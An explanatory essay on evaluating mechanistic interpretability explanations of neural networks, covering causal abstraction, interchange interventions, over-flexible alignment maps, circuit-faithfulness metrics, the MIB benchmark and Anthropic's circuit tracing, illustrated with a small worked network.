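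We could avoid choosing a masking value by looking for pixels that guarantee the label whatever the other pixels are. Chockler and colleagues reject this because they think it gives much less intuitive explanations of images. In the small network, the explanation for (7, 3) would need both inputs, since x2 could otherwise be above 7. A user of ReX could instead try several masking values and check whether the explanation changes. If it does, they should report the masking value along with the pixels.

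### What happens between the pixels and the label

ReX treats the whole network as one step, so it works on software whose owner keeps the internals secret, as is common in healthcare. But it also gives identical explanations for any two networks that compute the same function. On the input (7, 7), with a masking value of 0, either input alone is enough to restore the output of 7, so ReX's definition gives two explanations, x1 and x2, for both the two-unit and the three-unit network. Yet in the two-unit network, x1 wasn't a cause of the output being at least 7, and we could only tell by holding a hidden unit fixed.

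Similarly, the bus's rear tyre is enough to produce the label, but the network might be detecting a wheel, a dark circle or the texture of rubber. Someone could test these possibilities with new images, for instance by replacing the tyre with a plain black disc. They would have to examine the network's internal workings to find out which internal features it used and how it combined them.

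## How can the accuracy of a simplified causal explanation be measured?

Researchers can usually describe a network's internal workings with several simplified models. They can use causal abstraction to test each one by making matching interventions on the model and the network. Simple models of large networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers also need to measure how closely a model matches the network.

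### When a simple model matches exactly

The test needs four things:

1. A detailed causal model, such as the network with all its units.
2. A simple causal model with fewer variables, or with variables that take fewer values.
3. A map that translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and so also translates interventions.
4. Agreement. Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simple model.

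In symbols, the fourth condition is

τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i) for every allowed intervention i

where Lᵢ is the state of the detailed model after the intervention, τ translates states, ω translates interventions, and H_ω(i) is the state of the simple model after the translated intervention.

Take the small network as the detailed model. A simple model that we can call "gap and sum" has two intermediate variables, the gap between the inputs and their sum, and its output is half of their total. The map leaves the inputs and the output alone, translates Y1 + Y2 as the gap, and translates Y3 as the sum. Now suppose that on the input (7, 3) we set Y1 to 1 and Y2 to 5. The network outputs ½ (1 + 5 + 10) = 8. The matching intervention sets the gap to 6, and the simple model outputs ½ (6 + 10) = 8. They agree whatever values we choose, because the network only ever adds Y1 and Y2 together. Gap and sum is therefore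 an exact abstraction of the network. (Setting Y1 alone has no counterpart in the simple model, so the test leaves such interventions out.)

Geiger and colleagues prove that every map of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Calling a scarlet card red is an example of the last operation. Gap and sum merges the pairs (4, 0) and (0, 4) into a gap of 4. This merge is harmless because both pairs have the same effect on the output.

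### Matching outputs is not enough

Most people would find it more natural to say that the network compares the inputs and then picks the larger one. This "compare and pick" model has one intermediate variable, which represents whether the first input is larger. The model outputs the first input if so and the second otherwise. Its output is always right for positive inputs.

We can test the intermediate step with an interchange intervention, which replaces some internal values during a run on one input (the base) with the values they take on another input (the source). In the table, the base is always (7, 3), and we replace the values of Y1 and Y2, the units that do the comparing.

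| Source | New Y1 and Y2 | Network | Gap and sum | Compare and pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 4 and 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (3, 7) | 0 and 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| (9, 8) | 1 and 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| (2, 8) | 0 and 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

If the network compared the two inputs and then picked one, giving it the comparison from (3, 7) would make it pick the second input, 3, but it still outputs 7. With the source (9, 8), the result of the comparison stays the same, but the output changes because the network uses the size of the gap as well as its direction.

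Geiger and colleagues present "compare and pick" as an exact abstraction of this same network, but it is exact only if we never intervene on the comparison. They drop Y3, merge Y1 and Y2 into one variable, and then reduce that variable's values to yes or no. The first two steps are fine, but the third merges values that have different effects on the output. Separately, the test they print, whether Y1 is at least 0, always gives yes, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. They presumably meant "greater than 0". The mistake about exactness is confined to the example and doesn't affect their general theory, which can be used to show the mistake.

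### Worst cases and averages

A model that fails the exact test may still be close enough to use. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that this is normal in science. Their main example is a model of El Niño that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to a few states and makes informative but imperfect predictions.

They measure the distance between the two sides of the equation above, and take the largest distance that any allowed intervention produces in any context:

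error = max d(τ(Lᵢ), H_ω(i))

Here d measures the distance between two states of the simple model. If the error is at most α, the simple model is an approximate abstraction to within α, and if α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

A worst case can be misleading if it almost never happens, so Beckers and colleagues also give measures that use probabilities. One averages the error over contexts, and another gives the probability that the error is at least a chosen size, for people who only worry about serious mistakes. One simple intervention may also correspond to many detailed ones. For example, someone could set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore let researchers weight each way of carrying out an intervention by how likely it is.

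Compare and pick has the same ambiguity. On the input (7, 3), we can set the comparison to "the first is larger" by setting Y2 to 0 and Y1 to either 0.1 or 9. The network outputs 5.05 when Y1 is 0.1 and 9.5 when Y1 is 9, while the simple model predicts 7 both times. The simple model's error therefore depends on which values of Y1 we expect.

Geiger and colleagues give a more general formula:

score = S[Sim(τ(Lᵢ), H_ω(i))], with i drawn from P

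Sim compares the two states, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic, such as the mean, that summarises the results. The worst-case measure uses a maximum instead. Researchers then choose a cutoff, and the score should be below it if Sim measures error or above it if Sim measures similarity.

People have to choose the inputs to both formulas. Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the distance open because two researchers studying the same data may care about different variables; one might ignore errors about height and another errors about gender. The person proposing an explanation has to supply the simple model and the map, but the other choices should depend on how people will use the explanation. In the factory, the engineers should supply the distribution because they know which readings are likely. Whoever bears the consequences of mistakes has the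 best claim to choose the statistic and the cutoff. The formulas provide the measure of approximation that Vallverdú's account lacked, but people still have to defend these choices.

The error also depends on the order of the simplification steps. Beckers and colleagues show that if we first abstract the detailed model exactly and then replace the abstraction with a model that is always within α of it, the total error is at most α. If we approximate the detailed model first and then abstract, a small error can grow. For example, changing one input from 6.99 to 7.01 hardly affects the small network, but when the other input is 7, the change reverses the answer to "Which is larger?"

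### Adding only the tens

Geiger and colleagues illustrate their formula with a model that adds two whole numbers and a simpler one that adds only the tens. To add 27 and 64, the simple model rounds both down to the nearest ten and adds 20 and 60 to get 80. The correct sum, 91, rounds down to 90. The simple model is therefore off by 10, because it leaves out the carry from 7 + 4.

The error is always either 0 or 10. There are 100 possible pairs of last digits, and 45 of them add up to 10 or more. If all the pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. It changes if we expect different numbers:

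| Last digits | Mean error | Worst error | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, all equally likely | 4.5 | 10 | 45% |
| All from 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All from 5 to 9 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| First number ends in 1, second in any digit | 1 | 10 | 10% |

Both models are the same in every row. The explanation "it adds the tens" always gives the wrong total for two prices in a shop where every price ends in 9, and always gives the right total in a shop where every price ends in 0. The error depends on context, but it isn't a matter of opinion. A researcher could still mislead readers by testing only numbers with small last digits and reporting an error of 0, so a score means little unless the researcher also reports the distribution of inputs tested.

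The right error statistic also depends on how the simple model will be used. The mean error of 4.5 may be enough for someone estimating their spending over a year, even though it isn't the error in any actual case. Someone loading crates of 27 kg and 64 kg into a lift with a limit of 85 kg needs the worst-case error, because the simple model gives a load of 80 kg when the real load is 91 kg.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

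Researchers who study neural networks usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. In Geiger and colleagues' formula, Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and S is the mean. If the base and source are always the same input, swapping values changes nothing, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

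Suppose the small network takes two whole numbers from 1 to 10. There are 100 possible inputs and 10,000 ways to pair a base with a source. Gap and sum agrees with the network on all 10,000 pairs. Compare and pick agrees only when the first number minus the second is the same for the base as for the source, as with (7, 3) and (6, 2). This is true of 670 pairs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 6.7%, although its ordinary accuracy is 100%.

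The score counts all mistakes equally, so an error of 0.5 counts against an explanation as much as an error of 9. Compare and pick is off by 9 in the worst case and by about 2.3 on average, but the score doesn't reflect the size of these errors. This is sensible for a network that outputs labels, but less so for one that outputs quantities.

In a larger example from Geiger and colleagues, a simple model gets the maximum score. The task is called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to implement this algorithm. In the network's first hidden layer, four units process the first pair and four process the second.

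One of their tests uses the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), whose second pair matches. If we give the algorithm the source's result for the second pair, both results are "match", and its answer changes to "true". The network's answer also changes to "true" if we copy the source's values into its four units for the second pair.

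Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source when swapping one of the results, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources when swapping both. Geiger and colleagues confirm in code that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of this network.

### When the units don't line up with the variables

Networks that learn their weights are harder to test, because one unit often carries information about several things. Geiger and colleagues give a simple example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units that store the inputs rotated by 20°. The input (1, 0) produces hidden values of about 0.94 and −0.34, and (0, 1) produces about 0.34 and 0.94. Each unit mixes both inputs, so swapping one unit's value would disturb the representation of both. To swap only the first input, we have to rotate the values back, make the swap, and then rotate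 them forward.

For a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search, which starts with a rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent so that the network's output matches the algorithm's after as many swaps as possible. They used it to find the hierarchical equality algorithm in a network that had learned the task from examples, although the algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights.

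This makes causal abstraction far more useful, but it also creates a risk because the researchers now train part of the test to get a high score.

### Flexible maps can match almost anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the map to be any reversible function instead of a rotation. They proved that, under certain conditions, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences and digital images are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart and must have, for each output, some state that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The theorem covers interchange interventions, the kind researchers normally use.

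The small network shows how this can happen. Compare and pick predicts an output of 3 when we combine the inputs 7 and 3 with the answer "the second is larger". No real input produces that combination, so a flexible map can translate it into any hidden values that no real input produces. One such set is Y1 = 1, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 4, since one of Y1 and Y2 is always 0 for real inputs. These values give the predicted output, ½ (1 + 1 + 4) = 3. If the map assigns a suitable unused state to every such combination, compare and pick will pass every interchange test because the map contains the answers, even though the network is unchanged and still doesn't compare and pick.

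Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They trained a three-layer network on a version of hierarchical equality and compared three kinds of map. The first used individual units unchanged, the second was linear (rotations and reflections), and the third was a non-linear neural network, with ten layers in the main comparison. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the two results, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

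They then ran Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose a name.

| | Could the model do the task? | Could a non-linear map match the algorithm to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | No | Yes, perfectly |
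| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | Yes, less accurately |
| Trained, 160 and 410 million parameters | Yes | Yes |

An algorithm for a task can match a model that can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the network succeeds.

The result has limits. In the first experiment, an algorithm that copies the first input scored around 50% with all three kinds of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. They also describe the perfect map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it could be learned from limited data. But their high scores came from test examples kept out of training, so testing on held-out examples is not enough to rule out misleadingly high scores.

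One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build this restriction into the theory, because some networks may store information non-linearly, and researchers have found recurrent networks that seem to. They would rather treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. This is reasonable in principle, but the usual test is a high score under interventions, and a flexible map can achieve a high score even on a network with random weights.

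Sutter and colleagues see the same problem in older research on probes, where a powerful probe may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers have proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, or preferring probes with short descriptions. These proposals did not settle the debate, but they are still useful here. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, while linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The eventual success of the linear maps is much better evidence of what the model learned than the eight-layer map's score, which is almost uninformative.

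### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead by connecting two unrelated parts of a network, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes. Such a map needs one direction in the network's activations that separates the inputs into two groups, and another that changes the output when the activations are shifted along it. Combining the two directions makes the property that distinguishes the groups appear to control the output.

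We can build a case in the small network by adding a fourth hidden unit, Y4, that holds −1 during the factory's day shift and +1 during the night shift. Its connection to the output has a weight of zero, so it has no effect. Now we rotate Y3 and Y4 by 45° and swap one of the new variables, which amounts to swapping Y3 + Y4 while keeping Y3 − Y4 fixed. Let the base be (7, 3) in the day and the source (7, 3) at night:

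| | Y3 | Y4 | Y3 + Y4 | Y3 − Y4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, day | 10 | −1 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Source, night | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Base after the swap | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 7.5 |

The swap reads the shift from Y4 and writes the difference into Y3, so the output rises to 7.5, as if working at night had increased it.

More general linear maps make this easier. Sutter and colleagues show that a swap of one variable always has the form

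new state = base + (r · (source − base)) w

where r is the direction that the swap reads from and w the direction that it writes to. With a rotation, r and w are the same, so the map has to find one direction that does both jobs. Other linear maps can read from one direction and write to a different one. In the factory, such a map could read only Y4 and write any multiple of the difference into Y3, so it could make the night shift appear to raise the output by 3, or by any other amount. Sutter and colleagues prove that linear maps can always do this if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and tightly enough clustered. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

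Sutter and colleagues first tested a deliberately absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions, which is barely more flexible than a rotation alone. Copying the resulting variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs much more likely.

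The second experiment is more worrying, because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B is over 99% accurate at adding two-digit numbers, and other researchers had proposed that it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked very well.

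Sutter and colleagues then did three checks that a researcher could repeat for other claims:

- They moved the model's activations to points all over the two-dimensional space that the map had found, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, the two directions lined up.
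- They removed both dimensions from the model. Its accuracy at addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.
- They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number other than 10. It succeeded for every number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%.

The second check is the weakest because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, language models can sometimes compensate for parts that are removed. The researchers also don't fully define when two directions are "causally independent", and give only conditions that they think are usually sufficient. The model may still have a real carry variable that it stores non-linearly. But if a method can find a "carry" that adds 7 to a sum, which no real carry does, its high score for a carry that adds 10 is very weak evidence that the model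 carries at all.

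## Do explanations found in one context hold in another?

An explanation of a network can pass its tests on one set of inputs and fail on another. Sometimes this happens because the researchers were asking a different question the second time, which supports the view that explanations are relative to context. But the researchers may also have measured something badly, or the network may use different mechanisms for different inputs, which would be true whatever question the researchers asked.

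Most of the evidence comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour.

### The circuit that finds the other name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. They worked on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. (An attention head copies information from earlier words in a text to a later position.) Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The search for the circuit went roughly like this:

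1. Wang and colleagues generated many such sentences from 15 templates. For each one, they measured how much higher the model scored the correct name than the other name.
2. They made matching sentences with three different names, so that no name appeared twice.
3. They ran the model on an original sentence, but replaced one head's output with the value it has on the matching sentence. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, they kept the head.
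4. They looked for the heads that affect those heads, and worked back towards the input.
5. They ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over the three-name sentences, and checked whether the model could still do the task.

The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. If we count each head separately at each position in the sentence, the circuit makes up 1.1% of the total.

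The full model's average preference for the correct name was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance, which is the figure people usually quote. A simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads did about as well on the same test, so a good score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, to see whether the two still behaved alike. They usually did, but when the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal made the two behave differently, they found differences as large as 3.09. When they removed all the heads that normally copy the name, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

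The circuit is what mechanists call a sketch, because it doesn't cover the blocks of ordinary units between the attention layers. The researchers left these blocks in place, and the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are missing.

### Different substitutes, different scores

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. We can see why in the small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Suppose someone claims that Y1, Y3 and the output unit are the circuit for the input (7, 3). To test the claim, we have to replace the value of Y2 with another.

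| Substitute for Y2 | Output | Share of the full network's 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, its average over the factory's readings | 7 | 100% |
| 1.67, its average when both inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 7.83 | 112% |
| 4, its value for the input (3, 7) | 9 | 129% |

The claim is right for the factory, where Y2 is always 0. For a wider range of inputs, the circuit leaves out a part that matters. The substitute should therefore come from the range of inputs the explanation is meant to cover.

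In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seven earlier studies of language models each used a different ablation method. They then retested the circuit for names with small changes to the method.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use values from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
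| Ablate at every position in the sentence, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin with the repeated name, as in "When John and Mary" | Higher than for the opposite order |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence and then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave typical scores well over 100%, including the one that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. With other combinations, the researchers might have trusted the circuit less or found a different one.

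The last row of the table concerns how the score is calculated. Suppose the full model's preference for the correct name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Both calculations are used to answer the same question about the model, so the difference is no evidence that explanations are relative to context. It does show that a single percentage is hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it.

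The choice of substitute activations determines which contrast the circuit explains. Averaging over the three-name sentences removes information that differs between them, such as which name to write, but keeps information they share, such as that the next word should be a name. The circuit therefore explains why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it wrote a name rather than "the". Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if researchers want the circuit to include the part that makes the model write a name.

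Miller and colleagues found a clear example in a tiny network that had been compiled from written instructions, so its correct circuit was known in advance. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another text therefore changes nothing, which suggests the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero removes position information the network needs, which suggests it is. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding tools using values from other texts, but had scored the results against the circuit defined by zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three tools found the circuit perfectly.

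This is good evidence for a modest form of context-relativity. Both circuits are correct, and they differ because one explains only what varies between texts, while the other also explains what stays the same. Once researchers have chosen which question to ask, they get the same answer from each tool.

The scores also varied a lot between sentences, even with the method fixed. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average, but not on many of the sentences it was supposed to explain. The circuit may be incomplete, or GPT-2 may use additional mechanisms for some sentences, but we can't determine which from the scores alone.

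### A common test for circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tries to make such comparisons fairer with a benchmark that fixes the inputs and the scoring. Its four tasks are the task about names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Each input comes with fixed partner inputs that supply the substitute values.

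The score for a circuit is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The measure m is how strongly each one prefers the right answer for the original input to the right answer for its partner. A circuit that matches the network scores 1, and one that does no better than ablating everything scores 0.

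Scores of this kind can be far from 1, which suggests a serious error, even when the circuit's output is close. On the input (7, 3), replacing every hidden unit in the small network with its average over inputs from 0 to 10 still gives 6.67, which is almost right. The circuit with Y1 and Y3 gives 7.83, which is off by only 0.83, but its score is (7.83 − 6.67) / (7 − 6.67), or about 3.5.

Real circuits have had similar scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one type of sentence in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and 0.07 for another type in a Gemma model. As the researchers added more features to the circuits, the scores moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. This suggests that the original circuits lacked parts that mattered.

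MIB compares circuit-finding methods, not individual circuits. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. A method's final number measures how far its circuits' scores are from 1 across all ten sizes, so lower is better. The table compares choosing connections at random with the method that did best on average, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect without ablating connections one at a time.

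| Task and model | Random | Best method on average |
|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Easier science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Encouragingly, good methods beat random choice by a wide margin when everyone uses the same test, so poor measurement clearly doesn't explain everything. The methods did less well on the science questions, which resemble ordinary uses of a language model more than the sentences about Mary and John do.

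The choice of substitute still mattered. On names in GPT-2 small, a simpler version of the gradient method scored 0.03 when it searched with values from the partner inputs and 0.28 when it searched with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also tests circuits with values from the partner inputs. They say that the partner input largely defines the task. If it contains a random new name, for example, the task is to prefer the correct name to the random one, which isn't quite the same as producing the correct name.

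They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the names task. The best method on average scored 0.71 at ranking the circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and guessing should give 0.5. The highest score was 0.81. So methods that are good at finding circuits that reproduce a behaviour may be only fairly good at finding the connections that actually produce it.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a single variable of a simple causal model inside a network. In Llama 3.1, the variable for the position of the correct answer to a colour question passed 93% of interchange tests in the best layer. The variable for carrying a one in addition passed only 66%, and in the Gemma model the results were no better than chance. This fits the later finding that a convincing "carry" variable in Llama was an artefact of the search.

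### New sentences

None of this shows whether a circuit still works on inputs unlike those used to find it. MIB has a private test set for names, with people and objects that don't appear in the public data. This guards against circuits that work only for "Mary" and "John", but the sentences still have the same form. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2026 survey by Mueller and colleagues, points out that researchers seldom measure how widely their explanations apply, partly because suitable new examples take careful work to prepare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists generalisability among the field's open problems.

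Wang and colleagues tested their explanation of GPT-2 small on a new kind of input. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the name that appears twice, it should make more mistakes when both names appear twice. They gave it passages in which John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and the model has to name the person John gave milk to. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The explanation therefore correctly predicted a weakness on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to develop the explanation.

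However, the model still preferred the right name in 77% of the confusing passages, which ruling out repeated names can't explain. Heads that normally focus on the second "John" now focused on the second "Mary" as well, and the researchers acknowledged that they didn't fully understand what was happening. The circuit probably still plays a part in these passages, along with something else that the original sentences didn't reveal. This is evidence of a mechanism that depends on the input rather than on a reader's interests, much as Y2 only becomes active when the second number is larger.

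### Many explanations of the same network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks whether only one explanation passes when the behaviour, the inputs and the test are all fixed. It uses networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. They then removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of about 536 such interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

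The small network shows how one unit can be interpreted in two ways. If we give it only 0s and 1s, it computes OR, because the larger input is 1 unless both are 0.

| Inputs | Y1 + Y2 | Y3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0, in either order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Two explanations fit every row, but neither describes the mechanism correctly, because the network adds numbers instead of combining yes-or-no values. In the first, Y3 detects whether at least one input is 1, and the output copies that result. In the second, Y3 detects whether both inputs are 1, Y1 and Y2 detect whether exactly one is, and the output is 1 if either is the case. If we lower Y3 from 2 to 1 on the input (1, 1), the output should be 1 under the first explanation and 0 under the second, but the network gives 0.5.

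Interventions can therefore rule out some bad explanations, but they didn't leave Méloux and colleagues with only one. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. (This search used simple, limited maps. With unrestricted maps, even a network with random weights can match an algorithm.)

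As the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the second search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out, and an extra unit is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

These results don't show that explanation is relative to context, since Méloux and colleagues held the context fixed. Some of the explanations may be true together. For example, a network might contain two working copies of the same mechanism, and some of the 85 circuits may be larger versions of others. But one unit's job can't be only to detect "at least one" and also only to detect "both", so a test that both readings pass is too weak.

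Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter to people who only want to predict or control the network, as long as the explanation lets them do so. That is reasonable within the range of inputs these people have tested, but risky outside it. The two-unit and three-unit networks give the same output for all positive inputs, so an engineer could use an explanation of either one to predict the other, but not if a broken sensor sent a reading of −3.

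It is hard to say what the counts imply for large models. In a somewhat bigger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But when the researchers trained small networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A large language model has far more units than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but it also does far more tasks, which suggests fewer.

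### The same explanation for different networks

People could save a lot of work if an explanation of a small model also held for a large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way without first having to describe how they work. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task, and then compare the models' internal activations. If each model consistently resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other model, the two probably work differently and get a similarity score close to 0. If the variants can't be distinguished from the other model in this way, the score is close to 1.

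The first test used networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. The networks came from six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 networks made from each. Networks from the same program scored high with one another. Networks from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with networks from the counting programs, so the score also reflected broad similarities between programs.

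Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with the Pythia family on the names task. Other researchers had already found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched the one with 160 million, which suggests that an explanation of the smaller model would also hold for one more than 17 times as large. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

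I think this is some of the best evidence that an explanation can carry over to another context, but it depends on the earlier research. The variants are valid only if the known circuits include everything that matters, and ablation studies have shown how uncertain that can be. A high score also shows only that two models share an explanation, so we still have to work out what that explanation is.

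The GPT-2 and Pythia families compute the same answer in different ways, as the two-unit and three-unit networks do. This difference is in the networks, so using one circuit to explain both families would be a mistake regardless of who wanted the explanation.

The largest models of 2026 may not find the name in either of these ways. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model in these comparisons has fewer than 3 billion parameters. Even GPT-2 small and medium were hard to compare at first. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at the medium model and thought its behaviour seemed more complex, but later researchers found the same circuit in both. The problems with circuits don't necessarily get worse as models grow, since Llama 3.1 had some of the best scores in MIB.

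### Explanations of a single prompt

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has taken a different approach. Instead of looking for a circuit that covers a whole task, its researchers explain one response at a time and accept that the explanation is approximate. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method in 2025 and tried it on a model with 18 layers. It works roughly like this:

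1. They train a replacement model, which swaps the blocks of ordinary units for a larger set of features that people can interpret more easily.
2. For one prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement.
3. At each layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original's values and the replacement's, so that the final output is exactly the same.
4. They draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features active on this prompt influence one another and the output.
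5. They simplify the graph, then change the features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Without the error terms, the largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original model for only 50% of prompts, according to a summary by Knowledge Atlas.

The error terms correct the replacement's output for the prompt in question, but they leave its explanation unchanged. Suppose we replace the small network with "the output is the average of the inputs". For (7, 3) this gives 5, so we add an error term of 2 to match the network's output of 7. If x1 then rises to 8 and we keep the same error term, the replacement gives 7.5, but the network gives 8. The last step, testing the graph on the original model, is important because a replacement can match the network exactly on one input and still be wrong on another.

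*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it was using the intermediate step.

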